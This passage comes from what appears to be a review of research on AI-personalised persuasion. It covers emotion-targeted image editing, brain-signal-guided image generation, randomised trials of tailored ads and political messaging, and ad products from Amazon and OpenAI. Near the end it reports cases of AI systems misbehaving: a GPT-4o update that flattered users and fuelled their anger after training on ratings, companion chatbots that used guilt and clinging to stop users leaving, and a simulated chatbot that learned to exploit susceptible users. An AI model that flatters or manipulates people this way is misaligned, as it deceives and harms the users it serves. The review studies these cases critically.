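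Lin and Zhang also tested whether individual preferences are stable. People chose between two edits of one photograph, each based on a different idea, and later chose between the same two ideas applied to a similar photograph. They picked the same idea 66.85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a negative image, one participant kept preferring floating rubbish, and another preferred an arsonist. But shared taste could also explain this rate. If 79% of choices in each pair favoured the same idea, people would repeat their earlier choice about 67% of the time even if no one had a personal preference. A better test would check whether a person's earlier choice predicts the later one more accurately than other people's choices do.

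Lin and Zhang also showed some participants real photographs drawn at random from those with the target emotion. These succeeded on 84.69% of first attempts, compared with 75.36% for EROS's edits without memory. The comparison favored the real photographs because they did not have to resemble the original scene. But an operator that cared only about making people feel good or bad would have done better by choosing an existing picture than by editing one with EROS.

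EROS had its clearest advantage over the rival when the target was negative. Lin and Zhang suggest that safety restrictions make commercial models less likely to describe threatening or distressing scenes. Once its collection of ideas is complete, EROS can run entirely on a personal device, which protects the user's privacy but also means that no company can refuse a request for a distressing picture. Lin and Zhang hope that such systems will support mental health care, and give the example of making a photograph feel warmer for a homesick friend. Their experiments tested reactions to pictures, not the treatment of patients.

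### From a brain recording to a new picture

EROS needs an answer from the user after every picture, but a brain recording could provide feedback without one. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

MindPilot shows a set of pictures and records the EEG response to each. It turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers) and scores its similarity to a target vector. The score reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Pictures with higher scores are more likely to become "parents" of the next set. The program mixes the descriptions of two parents, and a diffusion model makes new pictures from the result. Because nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain's response, a statistical model uses the scores so far to estimate which changes would raise the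 score, and the cycle repeats.

For most of their tests, Li and colleagues replaced human participants with neural networks trained to predict EEG from a picture. Across the main part of the response, predicted and real EEG had a correlation of about 0.33, not far below the 0.39 that the team gives as a conservative estimate of the best possible result with such noisy recordings. In these simulations, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 for the best ones.

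Ten people took part in the live experiments. One experiment targeted a remembered picture rather than an emotion. Each participant memorised a picture for a minute, then viewed a series of others while EEG guided the choice of the next one. Over ten rounds, participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised. The team also checked whether the EEG scores matched these ratings, but excluded four of the ten people because of poor recordings, without documenting a numerical cut-off.

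MindPilot's emotion experiment used participants' ratings, not EEG, to guide each new round of pictures. Participants saw each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. This method is much like the tool described earlier, in which someone finds a picture by repeatedly choosing the closest of four. The system could also draw on 127 existing pictures with known emotional effects, so part of the rise may come from showing more of the pleasant ones. Participants knew that they were rating their feelings, unlike a viewer whose headset sends her brain activity to an advertiser.

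### Steering with predicted brain activity

An operator could use a model of the average brain instead of recording viewers' brains. TRIBE v2, which Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), predicts the brain's response to video, sound and text. They trained it on about 450 hours of functional MRI (fMRI) scans from 25 people. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

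Zhan and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to guide an existing image editor, *AffectDelta* (2026). The editor treats the target as a mixture of eight emotions, because one picture can evoke several in the same viewer. TRIBE v2 predicts how the brain's visual regions would respond to a photograph, and this prediction represents what should remain recognisable. A second network predicts how activity in regions related to emotion should change. Both predictions guide each of the editor's 20 steps.

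During training, TRIBE v2 also predicts the response to the finished picture. The program adjusts the added parts of the editor so that predicted activity in the emotional regions changes as it would for an example picture with the target emotion. It also penalizes edits that change predicted activity in the visual regions much more than the original editor would.

With this guidance, an image classifier classified 91.75% of the edited pictures as matching the target emotion, compared with 70.5% for the original editor. No person rated the pictures or viewed them in a scanner. Zhan and colleagues also selected the 400 editing requests after the fact, so the percentages may not hold for a fresh sample. Training had already rewarded pictures for matching the output of an emotion predictor, which makes a classifier a weak substitute for viewers.

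The brain predictions account for only part of the improvement. When the editor had the same kind of additions but no brain guidance, 78.5% of pictures matched the target emotion, so about 8 of the 21 percentage points came from other changes. Zhan and colleagues also replaced the emotional brain regions with randomly chosen ones. The editor's internal representations then corresponded less closely to predicted emotional activity, but the team did not report how often the pictures matched the target emotion. The choice of emotional regions may therefore matter less for the finished pictures than the method's name suggests.

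Still images are also an unusual input for TRIBE v2. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) explains that the model learned from moving video, so the researchers had to turn each picture into a three-second video in which nothing moves. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared the model's predictions for still images with an earlier study of real people and found agreement mainly in brain regions that handle perception. Emotional responses also depend on other regions. Zhan and colleagues use predictions for the brain's surface only. These leave out deeper structures such as the amygdala, which has an important role in fear.

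By default, TRIBE v2 predicts the response of a whole population. An operator could use it without collecting any data about the viewer, but it would make the same prediction for someone who finds a skull exciting and someone who finds it disturbing.

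## Randomised trials of whether individual tailoring works

To measure what individual tailoring adds, researchers have to give some people, chosen at random, a message made for each of them and give everyone else a single good message. The difference between the two groups' average reactions is the gain from tailoring. Few trials make exactly this comparison. In many, the tailored message also has a different format or author, or is compared with a message designed for a different kind of person.

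### A video that knows the customer's name

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalised video ads on WhatsApp with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly divided 21,328 existing customers into three groups. The first group received videos in which a digital avatar of the brand's ambassador gave each customer a message based on their purchase history. For example, the avatar greeted Esha, who had bought dishwashing liquid, by name and asked whether she had seen the new "Cleaner Sheets". The second group received a personalised picture with text, the usual format for marketing on WhatsApp, and everyone in the third group received the same video. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, the retailer's marketing team controlled what the avatar said, and the AI only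 matched its speech and face to the script.

The click-through rate for the personalised videos was 9.4 percentage points higher than for the personalised pictures and 6.5 points higher than for the generic video. These are large differences. If 10% of people had clicked on the generic video, 16.5% would have clicked on the personalised one. A later article by Zaino, *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, gives the gains as "9.4%" and "6.5%", which a reader could mistake for relative increases. A relative increase of 6.5% would raise a rate of 10% to only 10.65%.

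By subtraction, the generic video beat the personalised pictures by 2.9 points. The trial had no group that received generic pictures, so it cannot show whether personalisation helps pictures as much as videos. It also had no group that received personalised videos recorded by a person, so it cannot show whether AI did anything except make the videos affordable. The comparison with the generic video comes closest to measuring tailoring, but customers who hear their names in a video may click out of surprise, whatever product it mentions. A fourth group could have tested this by hearing their names followed by a product chosen at random.

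More clicks also don't necessarily mean more sales. Suppose 10% of viewers click on a generic video and a tenth of those buy, so 1% of viewers buy. If 16.5% click on the personalised video, but many are only curious and just 6% of those who click buy, the share of viewers who buy is still about 1%. Each customer received only one ad, and according to both articles, the effect may fade once such videos are common.

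### Emails and live ads

*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three randomised experiments in which a video game company sent emails to more than a million users. AI revised some of the emails, worked with people on some and personalised others. AI revision raised open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%. These were the best results, and revising an email doesn't require any data about the reader. Personalisation also helped in the short term, but effects on customer retention varied.

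In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) compared general text with text tailored to groups, rather than individuals, on Meta's platforms. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write ads for a newspaper article, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. Some ads adopted the group's supposed way of speaking, others added themes meant to appeal to the group, and others stressed different parts of the article. None of these strategies reliably increased likes, shares and other interactions. Among people over 55, 14% interacted with the ad that imitated their supposed way of speaking, compared with 19% for the general text.

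The test was too small to detect modest gains. Each version reached about 2,500 people across the four groups, and roughly a fifth of them interacted with it, so the margin of error when comparing two versions is about 2.2 percentage points either way. A proportional gain as large as AdLlama's 6.7% would have been only about 1.4 points.

Meta's testing tool also does not run a true randomised trial. It divides the audience at random, but Meta's delivery system then chooses who in each group sees the ad, so the versions may reach different kinds of people. El Fraihi and colleagues measured this selection in a separate experiment without targeting. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for an ad with no text, but 54.4% when the text imitated the way women supposedly speak. Text written in the supposed style of people over 55 reduced that age group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%. An advertiser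 who tailors an ad to older people could therefore reach fewer of them.

### The choice of comparison

Laboratory trials can control who sees which message, but their results depend heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 to write an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated which ad they preferred and took a personality test. Among 471 people, each standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation shift in preference towards the extraverts' ad. Openness and conscientiousness had smaller effects of this kind, and agreeableness had none.

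These experiments show that GPT-3 can write ads that suit different personalities, but not that tailoring beats a good general ad. Suppose extraverts give the extraverts' ad 6 out of 10 and the introverts' ad 4, and introverts do the reverse. Matched ads then score two points higher than mismatched ones. But if everyone would also give a well-written general ad 6, an advertiser gains nothing by finding out who is extraverted.

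Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, first studied ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model scored how well each ad would appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and participants took a test of the same trait. The mismatch between a person and an ad was

mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness score|

with both measured in standard deviations. A person one standard deviation above average has a mismatch of 0 with an ad that is also one above and a mismatch of 2 with an ad that is one below. The mismatch predicted how persuasive people found an ad, even after accounting for the person's openness and the ad's score. Simchon and colleagues also tested political ads that AI had tailored to personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the effects on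 individuals as small, though Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that such ads kept their advantage when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made both comparisons in one trial. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages, each about one of four political issues. Some people read a message tailored to up to nine facts about them, such as their age and politics. Others read either a message tailored to false information about them or the best general message GPT-4 could write. A control group gave their views without reading a message.

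On support for NATO, the general message moved opinion by 8.37 percentage points, the correctly tailored message by 5.62 and the falsely tailored one by 0.96. Correct tailoring therefore made the message significantly less persuasive, but a trial without the general message would have shown a gain of almost five points. Averaged over all four issues, the effects were 6.20 points for the general message, 4.83 for correct tailoring and 3.12 for false tailoring. Correct tailoring did not differ significantly from either of the others, and using more facts did not make it more persuasive.

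Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may not depend on the reader's traits, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes and written stereotypes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they reject the conclusion that AI cannot make tailoring work, and point out that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse than the general message to 0.9 points better. A small gain from tailoring is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least with this method.

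In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used the same three kinds of message to raise money for cancer charities. People and GPT-4.5 wrote short posts for 24 groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Readers divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities, each with a different kind of post. In the first study, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than general ones. In the second, personalised posts each raised 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

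The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both studies, so a better model does not explain the change. The human writers did change, and in the second study they were ordinary Americans who wrote the personalised posts for people of their own age, sex, politics and religiosity. The most successful could win $10. This may have helped, but the gain from personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI writers. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's personalised and general posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of seven.

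### Tailoring in conversation

A chatbot can respond to objections, which might make personal information more useful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received demographic information about the participant they were debating. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate with this information, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without the information. These are probably two ways of stating one result, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, which is a 64.4% chance.

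This comparison changes both the debater and the information, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4 being a better debater than the average participant. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, about one of 707 political issues.

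They tried three ways of tailoring the conversation:

- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons the person had written for it.
- They trained the model on conversations labelled with opinions, reasons and nine facts such as age and party.
- They trained a reward model on the same personal data to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method in any experiment added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points, so tailoring added about 5% to that. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points. The tailoring result falls within the confidence interval from Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier trial, so it is consistent with that trial's null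 result.

However, the conversations without tailoring still differed between participants. A participant who tells a chatbot that she opposes a new railway because of its cost will hear about costs, whether or not the chatbot has her profile. The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to what people reveal in the conversation. In the same experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single written message, and some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in its American studies that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

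| Trial | Model | People | Tailored version compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone ads | GPT-3 | 471 | Ad for the opposite personality | Preference 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations stronger for three traits, no effect for a fourth |
| Simchon and colleagues, first study | None (real ads) | 440 and 804 | Ads that fitted the person less well | Better-fitting ads seemed more persuasive |
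| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | Thousands | General message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 900 | Human without personal data | Odds 81% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models | 76,977 in all | AI without personal data | 0.43 points higher |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | GPT-4.5 | 658 | General post | No significant gain in donations |
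| Caffier and colleagues, second study | GPT-4.5 | 642 | General post | 13.7% of bonus compared with 11.1% |

The largest effects in the table come from trials that had no equivalent general message for comparison. The effect sizes are also on different scales, and *Successive Training Stages* cites an argument by Dehnert and Mongeau that persuasion scores from more and less interactive systems are not comparable. Pooling published trials would not settle whether tailoring works, because most studies of persuasion by language models give everyone the same message, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025).

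### Why purchase histories may be more useful than profiles

Most of the persuasion trials described people by a few broad traits. Knowing that a man is 60 and conservative helps little in predicting which argument for NATO would convince him. A record of what he has bought, watched or skipped may help more. In the image experiment by Bai and colleagues, for example, using a person's own past choices made predictions more accurate, but none of the political trials gave the model months of behavioural data.

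Purchase histories also let Kapoor and Kumar's retailer choose which product to advertise. The political trials fixed the opinion that the message had to promote, so tailoring could change only the argument. Someone who has just bought dishwashing liquid may not need another bottle but might want laundry sheets, and she may click because the ad shows something she needs. A gain of this kind shows that the operator found a relevant offer, but not that it can talk her into an unwanted one.

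The trials also differ in what the researchers measured. Most of the political trials asked for opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. In the second of two studies, chatbots including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first study, the effects on opinions and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but with so few versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

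These petition studies did not vary tailoring, but they imply that if tailoring has a small effect on opinions, its effect on what people do could be larger or smaller. Conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but mainly increased signing among people who already had. Tailoring might therefore be more useful for finding the reason that gets a supporter to act than for converting an opponent.

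General messages are also improving, which raises the standard that tailoring has to beat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people by supplying information. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached further. Its advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. The trials that isolated tailoring used older models. A stronger model might make better use of the same profile, but it would also write a better general message.

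### What a small gain is worth

An effect too small to matter to one person can still matter to an operator. Suppose an advertiser shows an ad to 100 million people and 1% of them buy the product after seeing a general version. If tailoring raised sales by 5%, roughly its proportional effect on opinions in the large 2025 study, 1.05% would buy:

100,000,000 × (0.0105 − 0.0100) = 50,000 extra customers

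Only one viewer in 2,000 would have acted differently. At a profit of $20 per customer, the advertiser would earn an extra $1 million, so tailoring would pay only if it cost less than one cent per viewer. A language model can write a short text for well under that. Kapoor and Kumar roughly estimate that a celebrity's avatar costs $120,000 to create and each personalised video about $1. Videos for all 100 million viewers would cost about $100 million, a hundred times the extra profit. Personalised videos make more sense for a retailer's existing customers or for expensive products.

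A gain this small is also hard for outsiders to detect. A trial needs about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.05% from one of 1.00%. A platform can reach that many people in its ordinary traffic, but none of the persuasion trials was nearly that large. A company could therefore know that tailoring works on its users even if every published trial of the same method has found no effect.

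The average may also hide large effects on a few people. Tailoring would produce an average gain of 0.43 points if it moved everyone by that amount, or if it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and no one else. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit a susceptible minority of this size. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people, but that the effect did not vary by gender, education or political affiliation. Such comparisons could still miss a vulnerable minority spread across all these groups.

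### Adapting to one person over time

None of the trials described so far tested a system that kept learning from one person's reactions over weeks. Most of the systems worked from a fixed profile. Even the reward model in the 2025 study learned from many people's changes of opinion, not from a long record of one person's.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but to about the same extent in all three groups. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* summarises, also found that access to past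 conversations did not make a chatbot more appealing, although people saw it more as a friend.

After the first day, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary version. The version with memory knew nothing about them yet, so personal data cannot explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions to personalise may have changed how it talked. The gap had narrowed by the end of the study. In a final task, people who used the version with memory accepted more plausible suggestions than those with the ordinary chatbot, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. Nobody had rewarded the chatbot for producing a target reaction, so the trial tested only the effect of personal information.

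A much smaller experiment did use a reaction signal during persuasion. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions for six to eight minutes at a time. In some conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size before each reply. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale in these conversations than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements, compared with 12 of 46 without.

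The chatbot with measurements also asked fewer questions and, unlike the other version, was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. A more assertive style might have persuaded people even without the heart and pupil measurements. The team could have tested this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's measurements.

The same idea would work for a trial lasting weeks. One group would use a system that adapts to each person's own reactions. Each person in a second group would receive messages adapted to the reactions of a randomly chosen member of the first, and a third group would receive the best general messages. Messages would be equally varied in the first two groups, so any difference between those groups would come from adapting to the recipient's own reactions. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether this adaptation works better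 than sending everyone the best general messages.

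## What deployed products show

Large platforms could run a trial like this in their ordinary traffic, but they mostly publish announcements, help pages and a few favourable results. These often leave unclear whether a product chooses content or generates it. The industry's vocabulary is also imprecise. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining hyper-personalization* that vendors use "hyper-personalization" for ads tailored to one person in real time, but that the term has no standard definition and no regulator uses it as a category.

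### Amazon's television ads

In May 2026 Amazon announced Dynamic TV Creative, a tool for the interactive ads on its Prime Video service, which viewers can respond to with a remote control. As Amazon Ads (2026) describes it, the advertiser uploads a single ad. When the ad is about to appear, the system looks at what the viewer has browsed and bought on Amazon, what they have watched on Prime Video, where they are and whether the product is available. It uses these signals to estimate how close the viewer is to buying, and then sets four parts of the ad:

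- The format of the product imagery depends on how familiar the viewer is with the product.
- The headline either introduces the product or addresses someone who is already considering it.
- The product details may be ratings, the benefits of Prime membership or the price.
- The button may read "Add to Cart", "Send to Phone", "Save to Cart" or "Visit Brand Store".

According to EMARKETER's *Amazon adds new targeting power to Prime Video ads at Upfronts*, viewers see a basic ad first and more personalised messages on later viewings.

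AdExchanger's *Amazon's Interactive CTV Ad Suite Now Includes Creative Optimization* explains that advertisers approve a list of options and Amazon's tool rotates through them, rather than writing a new ad for every viewer. Fabrice Rousseau, a director at Amazon Ads, said that each viewer sees the version "most relevant to them". The tool can resize the video but not otherwise change it, which Rousseau presented as an advantage for brands that are wary of AI.

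Four buttons, two kinds of headline, three kinds of product detail and, say, two image formats would make 48 possible versions, which millions of households would have to share. Amazon uses data about one household to pick the combination, but every part was made for a group. The tool is closer to Teracent's display ads of 2009 than to a video generator. Several people often share a television, so a woman who browses for running shoes may change the ad her husband sees.

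Amazon had published no results for the television tool when Rijo wrote in October 2026. A 7.2% higher return on ad spend is often cited alongside the tool, but that figure comes from Amazon's internal data from August 2025 and covers its wider system for buying ads, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Dynamic TV Creative brings personalized ads to Prime Video*. Return on ad spend is the sales credited to an ad divided by its cost, so a 7.2% gain would raise a return of $5.00 per dollar to $5.36. One format in the wider system lets advertisers upload up to 15 images and 15 headlines, from which Amazon's models pick the best combination, according to Amazon Ads' *Scale personalized ads with responsive e-commerce creatives* (2025). That gives up to 225 pairs, so the models are again mostly choosing from supplied material.

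The comparison may also overstate the technique's effect. According to PPC Land's *Amazon enhances Performance+ and Brand+ with AI improvements and insights*, it was between advertisers who used dynamic ads and advertisers who did not. Those who turn on such a feature may have bigger budgets or better pictures, so unless Amazon assigned it at random, some of the gain may come from those differences.

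Amazon also reports that interactive ads bring four times as many additions to shopping carts as streaming ads without interactive features. That comparison doesn't measure the effect of personalisation.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI also began by choosing among existing ads, but moved towards generation within nine months. It started testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched advertisers' ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits.

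The advertising business grew quickly, reaching an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then, most campaigns paid by the click or used bidding aimed at a particular outcome, so users' reactions had become central to how the system worked.

A system that matches ads to conversations works better with more ads to choose from. OpenAI asks advertisers for "a high volume and diverse set of ads", each with a different angle, in *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, calling variation "a real key to success".

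Since 30 October OpenAI has produced some of that variation itself. Southern (2026) confirmed in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* that a feature called creative enhancements is now on unless the advertiser opts out. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Ads Creative Enhancements Turn On October 30* (2026) quotes OpenAI's help page, where the company says it may write new text "to connect your offering to the conversation or user interests". It may prepare the versions in advance or write them in real time. In OpenAI's example, the headline "Fresh groceries delivered" becomes "Groceries for quick weeknight dinners" when someone is chatting about weeknight meals. The system can also translate the text, resize images and send people to a different page of the advertiser's website.

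Of the advertising products described here, this one comes with the plainest statement from a company that it generates text to fit the person who will see it. But much of the tailoring may be fairly general. The dinner headline would suit anyone who asked about weeknight meals, and a version prepared in advance could serve thousands of people. Text based on a user's own interests comes closer to individual tailoring.

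Users' clicks feed back into at least the choice of ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes selecting ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and a headline that gets clicks has better expected outcomes. This does not establish whether clicks also train the model that writes the headlines, as they did for Meta's AdLlama. The inputs OpenAI lists for rewriting an ad are the existing ad, the advertiser's landing page, the conversation and the user's interests.

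OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. During the first test, OpenAI also kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. The lonely man in the earlier example might therefore have seen no ad after telling ChatGPT how he felt, provided the system recognised the subject.

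In March 2026 the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads, but gave no numbers. A low dismissal rate would be weak evidence against manipulation, because people dismiss ads that annoy them, and influence they don't notice gives them no reason to dismiss an ad.

Early complaints have been about advertisers' loss of control. Digital Matters advised organisations whose wording had passed a legal review to switch the feature off, because OpenAI does not let them preview every version. Customers could also miss important information if the system dropped a disclaimer from an ad for a financial product.

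### An ad that answers back

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that people can talk to after clicking the sponsoring business's ad. Choi (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that the test involved some American advertisers, and that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. By December, advertisers could add a button such as "Chat with us" to their ads, according to Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enable Agent Chats*.

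A Sponsored Agent inherently tailors its output to the individual, because each reply answers what that person has just written. Withholding earlier chats from the agent protects privacy but may do little to limit persuasion. In the large 2025 study of political chatbots, a personal profile added little to what people revealed as they talked. For example, a customer who says that a mattress seems expensive has told the agent which objection to work on.

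That can help her learn that a cheaper model would suit her, or that she can return the mattress within a hundred days. Whether the agent would mention the cheaper model depends on its instructions and training. The label identifies who is paying but not the agent's goal.

### Meta's ads and two video feeds

AdLlama, Meta's best-documented ad generator, had no data about the person who would read the ad, and Meta's researchers did not claim that it wrote ads for individual viewers.

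In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta wanted to let advertisers create whole ads automatically by the end of 2026, with versions that change in real time. A car ad, for example, might show the car climbing a mountain to someone in a snowy region and driving on an urban street to someone in a city. The report described a plan, not a test of a product, and the car example would tailor ads to places, and so to groups rather than individuals.

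In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. At launch, people made the videos by writing prompts or altering other people's clips, and a recommender chose which ones to show. Meta said that the feed would become more personalised over time, referring to which videos it showed, not to generating them for each viewer. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader prediction, telling investors that the company's apps would soon be able to generate personalised content.

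OpenAI released its Sora app a few days after Vibes. It also offered a feed of videos that users had made with AI, often starring themselves or their friends. Users could tell the recommender in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and OpenAI said it was not optimising the feed for time spent. In March 2026 the company announced that it was closing the app. Video is expensive to generate, and an app can be too costly to run even if people enjoy it, so the closure doesn't show that generated video fails to hold attention. Sora also didn't test Karpathy's forecast of a generator that adjusts itself to each viewer's reactions, because people decided what to make, as they did on Vibes.

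### ChatGPT's flattering update

The clearest documented case of a product drifting after training on users' reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

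The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The explanation is plausible and fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which training on thumbs-up ratings made chatbots harmful, although it remains the company's diagnosis of its own product.

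Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. A test of whether people like a model cannot show whether they like it for a bad reason, such as flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

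This was mainly aggregate optimisation, because many users' ratings shaped one model that everyone received. OpenAI said that remembering a user's earlier chats sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and co-authors studied how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, respond when users say goodbye. They used a language model to play the departing user, collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and sorted the 1,200 replies by tactic. Some chatbots asked why the user was leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others said that they existed only for the user or described physically holding the user back.

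In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one such tactic. The sixth, Flourish, which aims to improve users' wellbeing, produced none, so a companion app can evidently operate without these tactics.

The team also ran four experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults. When a chatbot answered a goodbye with one of these tactics, people stayed longer and sent up to 14 times as many messages as people who received a neutral reply. The multiple is large partly because most people who get a neutral reply leave. People who received the tactics stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics, especially needy or controlling ones, also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

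A reply that increases use today can therefore reduce it next month, as clickbait can. But the study did not examine how the companies trained their chatbots. The clinging replies could have come from rewards for engagement, from instructions to play a devoted partner, or from romantic fiction in the training data. They are evidence that the products are manipulative, but not that the models learned to manipulate from users' reactions.

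Replika told *Wired* that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks, and that the company would continue to review the study. Character.ai said it had not reviewed the study and could not comment.

### Do image generators prefer fear?

A generator could also pick up an emotional slant before any operator gives it a target. People post emotional pictures because they attract attention, developers train generators on those pictures, and the generators may then make more of them. In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain looked for this slant in 10,000 prompt-image pairs from Stable Diffusion users. They used one program to label the emotions in each prompt and another to label the emotion in the resulting picture.

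About 60% of the pictures generated from fearful prompts expressed fear, as did nearly 40% of those generated from other prompts. Both rates were the highest for any of six emotions. Because fearful prompts are less common, more of the fearful pictures come from other prompts. If 500 of the 10,000 prompts were fearful, they would produce about 300 fearful pictures, and the other 9,500 would produce nearly 3,800.

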